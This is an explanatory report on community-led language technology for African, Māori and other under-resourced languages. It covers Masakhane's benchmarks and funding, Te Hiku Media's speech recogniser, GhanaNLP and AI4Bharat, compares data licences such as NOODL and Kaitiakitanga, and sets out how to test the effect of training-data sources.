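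*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate et al., 2020) puts crowdsourcing at the bottom of a scale of participation, because the public only supplies data. At the top, participants also define the problem and interpret the results. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, set a stricter standard in slides for SIGUL (2022), a workshop on under-resourced languages. He wants Indigenous people to lead a project or make up more than half of its leadership. He also wants their organisation to receive the grant and pay the outside partners, and he opposes universities storing the data unless Indigenous people hold the keys to the database.

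Te Hiku's speech recogniser meets all four criteria. The station wanted a tool to help revive the Māori language, its own staff did the work, and it controls the recordings and the model. Its 2024 paper on the system has seven authors, all of whom work at the station.

AFYA-LINGUA, a health project that won a grant in 2026, calls itself "community-grounded". Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the World Health Organization in Kenya as the project's lead and ten languages, including Wolof and isiZulu. No single community speaks all ten, so the main decisions probably rest with the WHO. It may consult speakers carefully, but that is different from letting them make the plan. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) groups Aya, the Cohere project that collects prompts and answers for chatbots, with Masakhane as bottom-up, community-based crowdsourcing. That label is also generous, because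 Aya's volunteers wrote the text but a company decided what to collect and why.

### How Masakhane works

Masakhane, the network of African language researchers, grew out of the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African machine learning school. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) dates its founding to 2018, and *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre et al., 2026) dates it to 2019. In 2018, African institutions accounted for only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language technology conferences. By 2020 Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries, and *Natural language processing for African languages* counts more than 2,000 members online, mostly in Africa.

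Anyone can join Masakhane, with or without a degree, and nobody has a fixed role. Members talk on Slack, meet weekly by video, publish their notes and vote on the agenda. Nekoto and colleagues describe how someone might join hoping to translate school materials, learn to train a model from the group's tutorials, and then tell translators which texts the model needs.

To make a translation benchmark in 2020, a Masakhane member picked a language pair they cared about and collected whatever parallel text existed. They set some sentences aside for testing and trained a model with a ready-made notebook on Google Colab. They then submitted the model, its settings and its scores to the group's public code repository, where later users could see whom to contact.

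New text often came through members' own connections, and a crawler would probably have missed it. Nigerian members translated their religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a translator at the parliament helped a technologist obtain official translations that are public but accessible only through internal tools.

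### The 2020 translation study

Thirty-three members produced 46 translation benchmarks in this way, mostly from English into 39 African languages. The resulting paper lists more than 40 people as authors. Its first author is "∀", the logical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole community.

Eleven volunteers then checked translations in nine languages. In ten days they corrected 707 of them, often asking family or friends which wording was right. The texts came from a Covid-19 survey and TED talks. The BLEU scores below measure, out of 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. In the last two columns, the reference is the speaker's corrected version of the same translation, so a model that needed no corrections would score 100.

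| Language | Training pairs | Score on JW300 test | Covid-19 survey, after correction | TED talks, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fongbe | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
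| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

When people correct a model's translation, they keep much of its wording, so the model should score higher against the corrected version than on the ordinary automatic test. For six of the nine languages, it scored lower. The models had learned to translate religious magazines and failed on a health questionnaire. The automatic test couldn't detect this because its sentences came from the same magazines. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the automatic JW300 score overestimated quality for every language except Yoruba, though in their own figures the scores for Shona and Swahili didn't drop either.

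They also found that the amount of training data predicted quality better than the JW300 score did. Across the seven languages in the survey column, the rank correlation with the corrected score was 0.86 for training size and 0.68 for the JW300 score. That is a small difference for seven languages, most of which had a single corrector. Two people corrected the Hausa translations, and their sentence scores correlated at only 0.56. Igbo had as much data as Yoruba but scored far lower on the survey, partly because Igbo has many dialects and the corrector had to settle on one.

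Most of these models were trained on JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses magazines that Masakhane later had to stop using. The magazines' publisher had no part in Masakhane's decisions, so even a project that speakers run from start to finish can lack consent from the publisher of its training text.

### Masakhane's datasets

Masakhane's later datasets draw heavily on news, and speakers label or translate the text by hand.

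| Dataset | What speakers did | Languages | Size per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasakhaNER | Marked the names of people, places and organisations | 10, later 20 | About 900 to 3,200 sentences in the first version |
| MAFAND | Translated news | 16 | 1,466 to 7,838 sentence pairs |
| MasakhaPOS | Labelled nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 20 | 1,200 to 1,500 sentences |
| IrokoBench | Translated tests for chatbots | 17 | 600 logic items, 250 maths problems and 500 exam questions for testing |

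These sets are far smaller than a web corpus, but most of them exist mainly to test models or to fine-tune them for one task. Speakers had less say in the aim of IrokoBench. They translated it, but the questions come from existing English-language tests, so a Hausa model can lose marks for not knowing things that few Hausa speakers have reason to know. In September 2025 *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counted 25 Masakhane datasets and 359 models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

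### From volunteer network to grant-maker

Masakhane now also has an office, salaried managers and a budget. The Masakhane Research Foundation, based in Kilifi, Kenya, runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which Chenai Chair leads. The Hub's five-year plan covers datasets, models and applications in more than 50 languages. Chair and her colleagues aim to reach a billion Africans by 2029.

Donors had been looking for an organisation to act as a hub for African language research, and Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reported that a group of them was in talks with Masakhane. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months. In January 2026 the Masakhane Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. According to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI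 gap* (2026), the money came from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development bodies.

The Hub wants 500 hours of speech per language, or 25,000 hours for 50 languages. At the Kenyan rates in the budget above, that would cost roughly $2.5 million to $3 million before salaries, software and rejected clips. The target looks affordable if rates are similar elsewhere, although finding speakers and reviewers for the smaller languages may be harder than paying them.

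In May 2026 the Hub launched LINGUA Africa with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Launches LINGUA Africa to Fund African Language AI* (2026) reports grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. About one in thirty applications won a grant, and five of the 26 lead organisations are based outside Africa, three of them in the United States.

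This changes who sets a project's aim. In 2020, a member who wanted a Dendi translator could build one. In 2026, an applicant still proposes the project, but Microsoft thanks its partners, including the Gates Foundation and Google.org, for helping to select the winners. Some winners are local, such as HausaNLP, a Nigerian research group that will build speech tools for four Hausa dialects, including that of Kano.

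### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media has archived its broadcasts since 1990. Mahelona (2022) recalls in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that large technology companies weren't interested when Te Hiku wanted speech recognition for Māori, so it built its own. By 2022 its machine learning work had attracted $15 million in funding. New Zealand's government funds its seven-year programme, Papa Reo, which is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build such tools too. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as the only national data science project of its kind not led by a university.

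*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station decides whether a model is ready. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers read each test report together. Over several versions, the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, and the word error rate on the station's own test fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data explains only part of the gain.

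One version of the model kept losing the text when a second person began to speak. To test for this, the specialists compiled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker, and the engineers trained the model on clips of different voices joined together. The new model mostly fixed the fault and had a lower overall error rate.

The specialists then noticed that it had introduced another error. Native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* ("to listen"), but everyone spells it with "wh". Earlier models had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. It also confused two tense markers, but since either word was grammatical, the team was willing to accept that error for now.

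Te Hiku held the model back because of the "wh" error. The organisation is accountable to the five tribes of the far north, and the model no longer transcribed their speech correctly. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English had trained the model to always write an "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with a lot of regional variation, from the public Kōrero Māori recording project, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. These additions fixed the problem and lowered the error rate again.

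A team that judged the model only by its error rate would have released it with the fault. A university lab that employed speakers of that dialect could also have caught the fault, but it would have been under less pressure to hold back a model that scored better overall.

Te Hiku refused an offer from Lionbridge, an American company that wanted to buy Māori speech data. But it shares its tools, under a licence it wrote. It also gets material from others, including training recordings from RNZ, New Zealand's national broadcaster.

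Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku's speech model is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, cites *Time* magazine as saying that this beats similar attempts by major technology companies. The claim is plausible, but Te Hiku's benchmark reflects the speech it cares about most, and the gap could be narrower on other recordings.

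Tribal control can give contributors unequal say. People from all over New Zealand contributed to Kōrero Māori, but Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, so a speaker from the south has less influence over the model than one from Kaitāia, where the station is. Guardianship is also unsettled for a voice model at the University of Waikato. Te Taka Keegan, a researcher there, built it from thousands of sentences by one respected speaker, and he is talking with her three tribes about becoming its guardians. Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) also reports that a local company has donated the computing for one year, after which somebody will have to pay for the server.

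### GhanaNLP and AI4Bharat

GhanaNLP is a volunteer-driven group that builds language technology for Ghana. With money from Google, it paid professional translators to produce 41,513 sentence pairs between English and five languages: Twi (14,875 pairs), Fante, Ewe, Ga and Kusaal. The sources include Wikipedia and *Oliver Twist*, and the pairs cover several dialects of each language.

Gyamfi and colleagues kept only sentences with a subject, a verb and a complement, and dropped those that begin with a pronoun. This makes the data tidy, but many everyday sentences begin with "I", "you" or "she". A translation model trained only on these sentence pairs may do worse on text messages than on novels.

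Researchers can use the pairs for free, while businesses need a paid licence. Five of the paper's seven authors also work for Khaya AI, whose translation app uses the data. So Ghanaians set the aim, did the work and wrote the paper, and some of the income may stay in the country. But a small group of engineers and linguists makes the decisions, and a Kusaal speaker in the north has no obvious way to overrule them.

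AI4Bharat, a lab at an Indian university, involves speakers closely in data collection but keeps control of the project. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) describes the lab's IndicVoices collection, which covers 22 languages. Pairs of speakers act out scenes such as a rice dealer talking to a customer. After a pilot in a rural district, the lab replaced a scene about hailing a cab with one about arranging transport for cattle or grain. It paid people the local daily wage, let them skip any task, and recorded some speech over telephone lines to include people without smartphones.

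By the four tests, IndicVoices is a well-run university project. Speakers influenced the content, but the lab, AI4Bharat, chose the goal and keeps the data. The project may still serve speakers better than an unfunded community-led one would. AI4Bharat's tools already translate court documents for the supreme courts of India and Bangladesh.

AmericasNLP, a yearly workshop on Indigenous languages of the Americas, starts closer to speakers' needs. One of its contests, for software that writes language-teaching exercises, came from researchers' work with Mayan communities in Mexico.

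### Small curated sets and large scraped ones

Te Hiku's 90 hours are the best example of a small, well-chosen dataset doing what a much larger one could not. Added to 5,000 other hours, they made up less than 2% of the training data but helped to restore a dialect that the other hours had drowned out. The engineers added the synthetic speech at the same time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

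The MAFAND paper similarly found that the best way to adapt a large existing model to a new language or subject was to fine-tune it on a few thousand good translations. It did not find that those translations could replace the large model's original training data.

Other comparisons favour volume. In Masakhane's 2020 study, models for languages with more text usually did better, even though the text was religious. In the tests described earlier, an English–Sinhala model trained on the best pairs from a scraped corpus did better than one trained on a human-curated set, and models trained on a hand-picked Basque corpus did no better than those trained on two scraped ones.

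A small curated dataset is most useful when it supplies something the large corpus lacks, such as a dialect, a subject or a way of speaking. Speakers are better placed than outsiders to know what is missing. Community-led documentation can also produce larger and better datasets than visits by linguists, according to evidence from the Pacific cited in *Vavanagi* (2026), a paper on a platform run by Hula speakers in Papua New Guinea.

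### Who pays, and who benefits

Much of this work is unpaid. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026), a member of the African research community he describes, argues that communities often give intensive labour without matching pay, recognition or control over the models. Masakhane's defenders can reply that its volunteers choose their own projects and become authors. In a voluntary 2020 survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, though satisfied members may have been more likely to respond. A publication also helps a graduate student more than the relatives who helped with the corrections. The Hub's grants can be used to pay people, but they do not guarantee that the money reaches speakers.

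Foreign funding also raises concerns about dependence. Google supported Masakhane's first models with a cloud computing grant and now co-funds the Hub. In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub calls for independent African infrastructure and for partnerships that go beyond the relationship between funder and recipient, but the Hub's largest programme gives out credits for Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A project that builds its service on free credits may find it expensive to move elsewhere when they run out.

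Few organisations avoid depending on outside technology companies. Te Hiku trained its model with Nvidia's software, and Mahelona's slides mention a database on Amazon's cloud. His rule is to pay for storage and stay off free platforms such as YouTube, whose terms give the company rights over what people upload. A paying customer with backups elsewhere can switch providers, so the contract may matter more than the provider's nationality.

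Community projects have also reached only a small share of languages. By Marivate's count, at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have speech recognition, 64 are in a major benchmark and 20 have a regional language model. SEACrowd, a similar effort in Southeast Asia, covers 36 of the region's roughly 1,300 languages. Volunteers tend to speak languages with many university graduates, which leaves out the smallest ones. However, Masakhane's 2020 benchmarks included 16 languages from the lowest category in a common ranking by resources. Among the LINGUA Africa projects, five list Swahili and only one covers Tjwao and Doma, two of the languages Microsoft calls underrepresented.

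Companies can use open data to build their own models. HausaNLP released AfriSenti, a set of posts labelled by sentiment, and Cohere used it to build the Aya model. Hausa speakers gained a model that covers their language, while Cohere avoided having to buy or make that training data. The same could happen with LINGUA Africa, which strongly emphasises open datasets and has two AI companies among its funders. Te Hiku and GhanaNLP restrict reuse so that companies cannot freely use their data in this way. As a result, a student in Kumasi who wants to start a business using GhanaNLP's Twi pairs also needs a paid licence.

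### Sovereignty beyond data

*An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) reports on a workshop that Nigatu helped organise at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. Participants thought that discussions of sovereignty had focused on data, and that a people also needs some control over computing, storage, research, policy and funding. They wanted communities to benefit through direct economic gains. Nigatu calls merely including African languages in a large data collection effort "borderline theatrical".

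Searches for data can also follow standards set outside the language community. The AfirkaLLM team found that African languages make up very little of Common Crawl, but much African material has never been on the kinds of sites that crawlers or dataset libraries cover. The African AI Atlas project looked beyond the usual repositories and found 7.5 times more data. Much of it doesn't meet the usual definition of a dataset, because people had to work around poor connections, power cuts and missing tools. Some of it may be hard to train on, and the count doesn't show how much is usable.

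Participants disagreed about where the money should come from. Some pointed to China and India, where governments invested heavily, and others replied that those programmes had harmed people and the environment. Some wanted fast growth through private investment, while others preferred slower work that starts from what communities want. Some supported persuading African businesses to replace part of the Western funding, although a Nairobi firm that pays for a dataset will expect a return just as a foreign one would.

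A cooperative is one way to keep such returns with the people who do the work. Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records a $1 million grant for the Huniki Federation, in which African language technology startups jointly sell services in under-resourced languages. The American grant ends in July 2028, and by then the startups will need enough paying customers to continue without it.

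## Choosing a licence and controlling reuse

A community that has collected its own recordings must decide who else may use them. Most collectors do this with a licence, a standing permission for anyone who obtains the data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) quotes a seventeenth-century English judge who held that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". So where the law already allows a use, the user can ignore the licence's conditions.

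### What there is to license

Licences for text usually rest on copyright, which protects an author's original work for a limited time. A blogger normally has copyright in her posts, but nobody has copyright in a folk tale that people near Kano have retold for two centuries. However, whoever records a telling of the tale normally has rights in the recording, and many countries give the storyteller rights in her performance.

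It can be unclear whether copyright protects a single sentence. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that copyright can protect an eleven-word extract if it reflects the author's own creative choices, but "The rains were late this year" would probably fail that test. Someone who selects and arranges 10,000 plain sentences may have copyright in the collection, but others can still reuse the individual sentences. The EU gives database makers a further right, but only if they are based in Europe, so a Nigerian cooperative wouldn't qualify. A word list may therefore contain almost nothing to license, while a speech dataset normally comes with rights in every recording.

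The writer or publisher of a text owns its copyright, regardless of who speaks the language. In *The NOODL license*, a 2025 talk, Omino recalls that Masakhane's members asked how an American organisation could own the JW300 text, which was in languages from all over Africa. She replied that this was how the law worked.

A contract can fill some of these gaps, because two parties can agree on terms for material that has no copyright. But it binds only the people who accepted it, whereas copyright also binds strangers, with exceptions. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, explains that its licences cover only rights the licensor can grant and don't regulate uses that need no permission. If an American court decides that training a model is fair use, a company there can train on copyrighted data without meeting any of the licence's conditions.

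### Five sets of terms

Under CC0, the owner gives up all rights to the data as far as the law allows. CC BY 4.0 lets people use the data for any purpose, including sale, if they credit its creators and note any changes they make. The other three come from communities or researchers who found those terms too generous.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Okorie and Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which sets different terms for richer and poorer countries. Lelapa AI, a research lab that Marivate co-founded, developed the Esethu licence. According to Tarkowski's *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), Esethu was inspired by NOODL but sets different terms for Africa and the rest of the world.

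| Licence | Who may use the data free | Who must pay or ask | What comes back to speakers | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Everyone | Nobody | Nothing | There are no conditions to breach |
| CC BY 4.0 | Everyone who gives credit | Nobody | Credit, usually to the collector | Permission ends, but returns if the user fixes the fault within 30 days of discovering it |
| Kaitiakitanga (version for the Rongo app) | Te Hiku, for purposes that fit Māori values and help the language | Everyone else | Tools and research that support Māori | No clause |
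| NOODL | Users in developing countries | Users in high-income countries | A benefit that the data's owner names | Permission ends, but returns if the user fixes the fault within 30 days |
| Esethu | Users in Africa get separate terms | Users elsewhere | Income goes into more data and local jobs | Tarkowski and Marivate and colleagues give no details |

The Kaitiakitanga licence mostly governs what the guardian of the data may do. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them, and sharing makes Te Hiku their guardian. A separate version covers the programming interface to Te Hiku's speech tools. Kukutai (2024) reports that this version prohibits surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora. Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run thousands of recordings through the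 tools and train its own model on the transcripts. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to adopt the licence, but they can write similar ones themselves.

NOODL gives users in developing countries a free, irrevocable licence, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT at Strathmore University. The licence treats a country as developing if the World Bank doesn't class it as high-income. Users in these countries must share adapted versions under the same licence and only within developing countries. Everyone else must also share adapted versions under the same licence, and before using the data they must provide a benefit, which can be money, computing time, training or a role in building the product.

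Because the licence is irrevocable, a speaker who withdraws after release cannot end existing users' permission to use the version that contains her recordings. CC BY is also irrevocable, so a consent form for either licence should explain this.

### One dataset, four users

Suppose a farmers' cooperative near Kano records an hour of Hausa conversation from each of 200 speakers. A student in Kano wants the recordings for a thesis, and a German university wants them for research. A start-up in Kano wants them for a farm advice line it plans to sell, and a large American AI company wants them for a general model it is training.

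| Terms | Student in Kano | German university | Start-up in Kano | American AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| CC BY 4.0 | Free with credit | Free with credit | Free with credit | Free with credit |
| Terms modelled on Kaitiakitanga | Asks, and probably gets a yes | Asks, and explains how Hausa speakers benefit | Asks, and may have to share profits | Asks, and may get a no |
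| NOODL | Free, shares adaptations alike | Provides a benefit first | Free to use, but sales are in doubt | Provides a benefit first |
| Esethu | African terms | Terms for the rest of the world | African terms | Terms for the rest of the world, probably with a fee |

NOODL groups the German university with the AI company, though the university has nothing to sell. CIPIT defines a free user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a student who moves from Kano to Berlin could lose the free terms. In April 2026, Tarkowski pointed out that China was not classed as high-income, so a large Chinese AI company would have qualified for those terms. Esethu closes that gap, but it also groups a university in Bangladesh with Google. A limit based on a user's revenue would fit the aim of both licences better, though the cooperative would have to check users' financial accounts.

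Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they build only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT's summary describes the same rule. Under that rule, the start-up could sell its Hausa advice line in Germany but not in Kano. The rule presumably protects communities from paying for products made from their own speech, but it also keeps local firms out of their home market. Tarkowski, however, examined the legal text and found no general limit on commercial use. Given this disagreement, a start-up should get the owner's position in writing before it spends any money.

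NOODL also leaves the benefit open. It requires users in rich countries to transfer whatever the dataset's owner has indicated, so the cooperative needs to publish a figure or a list before anyone asks. Contributors can record their roles and percentage shares at the start on a "split sheet", a form offered alongside NOODL. If the AI company paid $5,000 and the sheet gave speakers 60%, each of the 200 speakers would receive $15, about what the Kenyan speech project paid for one accepted hour. A cooperative might prefer to spend the $5,000 on something its members can share.

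### Why Swivuriso chose CC BY

Marivate and colleagues released the 3,000 hours of Swivuriso under CC BY 4.0 to provide open access, and they credit the licence with encouraging legal certainty and international research. They also write that the choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data, because uniform terms can weaken a community's control. They consider simply declaring an open licence "no longer sufficient".

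The team knew the alternatives well, since it included Okorie, a designer of NOODL, and Marivate, a co-founder of the lab behind Esethu. The paper doesn't explain why they chose neither licence. Funders may be part of the reason. Tarkowski reports Okorie's view that the organisations paying for African datasets have enormous power over how people share them, and typically require CC0. But Marivate and colleagues don't link the licence to their own funders.

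CC BY allows reuse for any purpose, so a statement against voice cloning that accompanies a CC BY dataset is probably a request that the licence does not enforce. A speaker whose voice someone clones would have to rely on privacy or personality law in her own country or the cloner's. A collector who wants an enforceable ban needs a different licence, or a contract that each user accepts before downloading.

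### GhanaNLP's case-by-case approval

Gyamfi and colleagues chose a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for GhanaNLP's translated sentences and added their own terms. Universities, governments and charities may use the data for public benefit. Nobody may use it for military purposes or remove its references to culture and dialect. Companies must write to GhanaNLP, which decides each request individually.

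This lets the group charge a multinational more than a two-person firm in Accra, or refuse a request. But applicants can't predict the group's decision because the paper gives no prices or criteria. A start-up that competes with Khaya AI, the company where most of the authors work, also has to ask its rivals for permission. An outside panel could make those decisions more credible.

The licence may also impose restrictions that GhanaNLP has no right to impose. Some of the sentences come from Wikipedia, whose licence allows commercial use and requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. A translation is an adaptation, so GhanaNLP probably can't forbid commercial use of translated Wikipedia passages that are long enough to be protected by copyright. The dataset lists its sources collectively rather than sentence by sentence, so it would be hard to tell which pairs this affects.

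### Controlling access through a platform

A platform can add a contract to the licence. If users must identify themselves and accept terms before downloading, the owner has a list of names and an agreement to enforce, even where copyright is weak. Tarkowski mentions that Harvard's law library is trying gated access for public domain collections. Hugging Face also lets dataset owners require access requests and monitor use.

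Mozilla Data Collective lets communities control the reuse of their datasets without building their own website. According to its staff in the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, data owners host their datasets on the platform, set the licence and distribution settings, and decide whether to charge. Buyers can read the documentation and contact the community directly. Mozilla keeps Common Voice under CC0 and presents the new platform as an option for people who want less open terms.

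The platform also hosts DhoNam, a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Wanzare led the work at Maseno University, which CIPIT's *NOODL* names as the first institution to apply the licence, in 2025. Contributors discussed in workshops how to share the data, and chose NOODL themselves. Their choice is a better basis for a licence than a collector's, since Okorie found that many people in African language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them.

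Mozilla's description covers what owners can do but gives no figures for how many charge or what they earn. Access control also depends on someone at the platform or in the community checking applications, and a company employee who applies with a personal email address could pass for a student.

### Reuse against control

Okorie and Omino illustrate the case for restriction with a composite story based on conversations with African researchers between 2019 and 2024. A team creates language data in 20 African languages, and its funder releases everything under CC0. A global company soon uses the data to build a translation tool, which it sells at a price that the schools and start-ups that helped cannot afford.

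The team still has the data and can build a cheaper tool, but Tarkowski argues that a company with more computing power and other datasets gets to market first and may take the customers before a local product exists. An ordinary non-commercial licence would stop the company but also the local start-ups, which is the best argument for setting different terms for different users.

But the argument holds only if the company wants the data badly enough to pay. For a language with a small market, it may leave the data out. In the Swivuriso tests, 100 extra hours of training speech clearly lowered the error rate, so withholding that much could make a multinational's phone software noticeably worse for the speakers who rely on it.

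There is better evidence that openly released data gets used than that speakers benefit from it. Cohere trained Aya on HausaNLP's open sentiment data, and Gatere could find the faults in the Kenyan speech files because anyone could inspect them, but neither case shows that money or jobs reached the speakers. The evidence for restricted release is weaker still. When Tarkowski assessed NOODL in April 2026, DhoNam was its only significant use, its benefit-sharing rules were unfinished, and he recorded no payment from a user abroad. Mozilla commissioned his report and had supported the licence's development, so he had little reason to understate its success.

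Restricted terms also take work, because someone has to handle the requests. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) explains that a small team can't answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those supporting them. Suppose the Kano cooperative gets 60 requests a year, 50 of them from students and researchers, and spends three hours on each, or 180 hours in total. If its terms approve non-commercial research in advance, the total falls to 30 hours, which the cooperative can spend negotiating with companies.

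For the invented Hausa dataset, a sensible choice would be free research use anywhere, free commercial use for small local firms, and a negotiated fee for large companies, with a separate ban on voice cloning. None of the five licences combines all these terms, so the cooperative would need a lawyer to write one that does. If it can't afford a lawyer, or has nobody to handle requests, choosing CC BY would be more honest than choosing a licence it won't administer. For ceremonies or recordings from a very small group, the cooperative should use ask-first terms or not release the files at all.

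### After someone copies the data

Restricted data can leave its platform through ordinary sharing. A student downloads the Hausa recordings, fine-tunes a model, and uploads the recordings to a sharing site so that others can repeat the experiment, but leaves the licence field blank. A corpus builder then merges them with 50 other datasets. The builder never accepted the platform's contract. Copyright in the recordings still applies, but the builder may not know who owns them.

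The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of hosting sites showed that this kind of mistake is common. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Gordon and Madekufamba, 2026), a study of 249 projects, notes that the terms of many African datasets remain unclear. JW300 kept circulating after its removal, but its makers had described it as free for non-commercial use, so its case may overstate the risk for a dataset with strict terms from the start. Speech is also less exposed than text to web crawls, which mostly collect pages rather than audio files.

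Okorie and Omino concede that owners may be unable to trace infringers, let alone take action against them. Even if it identified the infringer, the cooperative would probably have to sue a company in California, at a cost far above any likely fee. The 30-day repair period in NOODL and CC BY works well for a missing credit, but after training, payment seems to be the only way a company could repair a breach.

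Owners can make copying easier to detect by planting a few invented sentences in a text dataset, such as a proverb that nobody uses, and later checking whether a model completes them. A match would be good evidence of copying, but a model can train on the dataset without memorising those sentences. Okorie and Omino would rather have governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers who use other people's datasets. That would spare each community a lawsuit, although a Nigerian regulator would still have limited power over a company with no office in the country.

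The surest protection is to share fewer copies of the data. A cooperative can keep the recordings on its own server, let approved users train there, and release only the finished model. This adds computing costs, and people can still extract some information from the model. Owners can also withhold part of an otherwise open dataset. Marivate and colleagues kept 5% of Swivuriso as a private test set so that researchers can compare models on speech the developers have never had.

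## Measuring how the source of the data affects a model's output

A cooperative deciding whether to withhold its recordings needs to know how much the source of the data changes the model, as does a developer choosing between curated and scraped text. The most direct test is to train copies of one model on equal amounts of text from different sources and ask every copy the same questions.

Suppose a lab wants to compare the effects of training on Hausa news and on Hausa scripture. It trains one copy of a pretrained model on ten million words of news and another on ten million words of scripture, with identical settings. It repeats each run a few times because results vary by chance. Hausa speakers write the test questions and grade the models' writing without knowing which copy produced it.

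The same design can test three different claims, depending on what the lab varies:

| Claim | What differs between the two sets of text | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Quality matters | The share of correct, natural text | Amount, subject and permission |
| Domain matters | The subject and style | Amount, quality and permission |
| Consent matters | Whether the writers agreed | Amount, quality and subject |

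Several confounds can make the comparison misleading:

- Amount: scraped corpora are usually far larger than curated ones, so a gap in scores may only reflect size.
- Topic: a model trained on news does well on a test made from news, even if the text was poor.
- Tokeniser: this software cuts text into the pieces that a model reads. One built mainly from English cuts Hausa words into many small fragments, which makes the same text harder to learn from.
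- Translated tests: questions translated from English favour models trained on the subjects that English-language exams cover.
- Order: the text a model reads last usually influences it most.

*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on South Africa's eleven official written languages, using a corpus that was 84% Afrikaans and English. When the researchers capped those two languages at 25% each, test scores fell. But unless they repeated text in the other nine languages, the cap would have shrunk the corpus from 3.8 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion, so the lower scores are weak evidence against a balanced mix.

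### Early comparisons in Yoruba and Twi

*Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2019) compares word embeddings trained on curated and scraped text in two West African languages. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Native speakers translated a standard English test of 353 word pairs, each with a human similarity rating. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the words' embeddings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

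| Training text | Twi tokens | Twi score | Yoruba tokens | Yoruba score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (ready-made embeddings) | – | 0.14 | – | 0.14 |
| Clean text | 735,000 | 0.35 | 1.6 million | 0.32 |
| Clean text and a little noisy text | 742,000 | 0.39 | 2 million | 0.30 |
| Everything, including JW300 | 16 million | 0.39 | 13 million | 0.39 |

For Twi, 742,000 selected tokens did as well as 16 million mostly noisy ones. With a second training method, which also learns from single characters, the small set scored 0.44 and the large one 0.38. The Twi test used only 274 of the pairs, so chance could explain much of the gap between 0.38 and 0.44, but not the gap between 0.14 and 0.39.

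Adding JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, gave the best score for Yoruba but no gain for Twi. Yoruba speakers rated the Yoruba text as clean, with the accents that mark tone in place, while Twi speakers found misspellings and mixed dialects in the Twi text.

The study by Alabi and colleagues also gives a rough measure of the tokeniser's effect. Further training on Yoruba text raised a multilingual BERT model's score for finding names and dates in Yoruba news from 27.1 to 56.4. Replacing the model's multilingual vocabulary with a Yoruba one, with the same training text, raised the score to 60.1.

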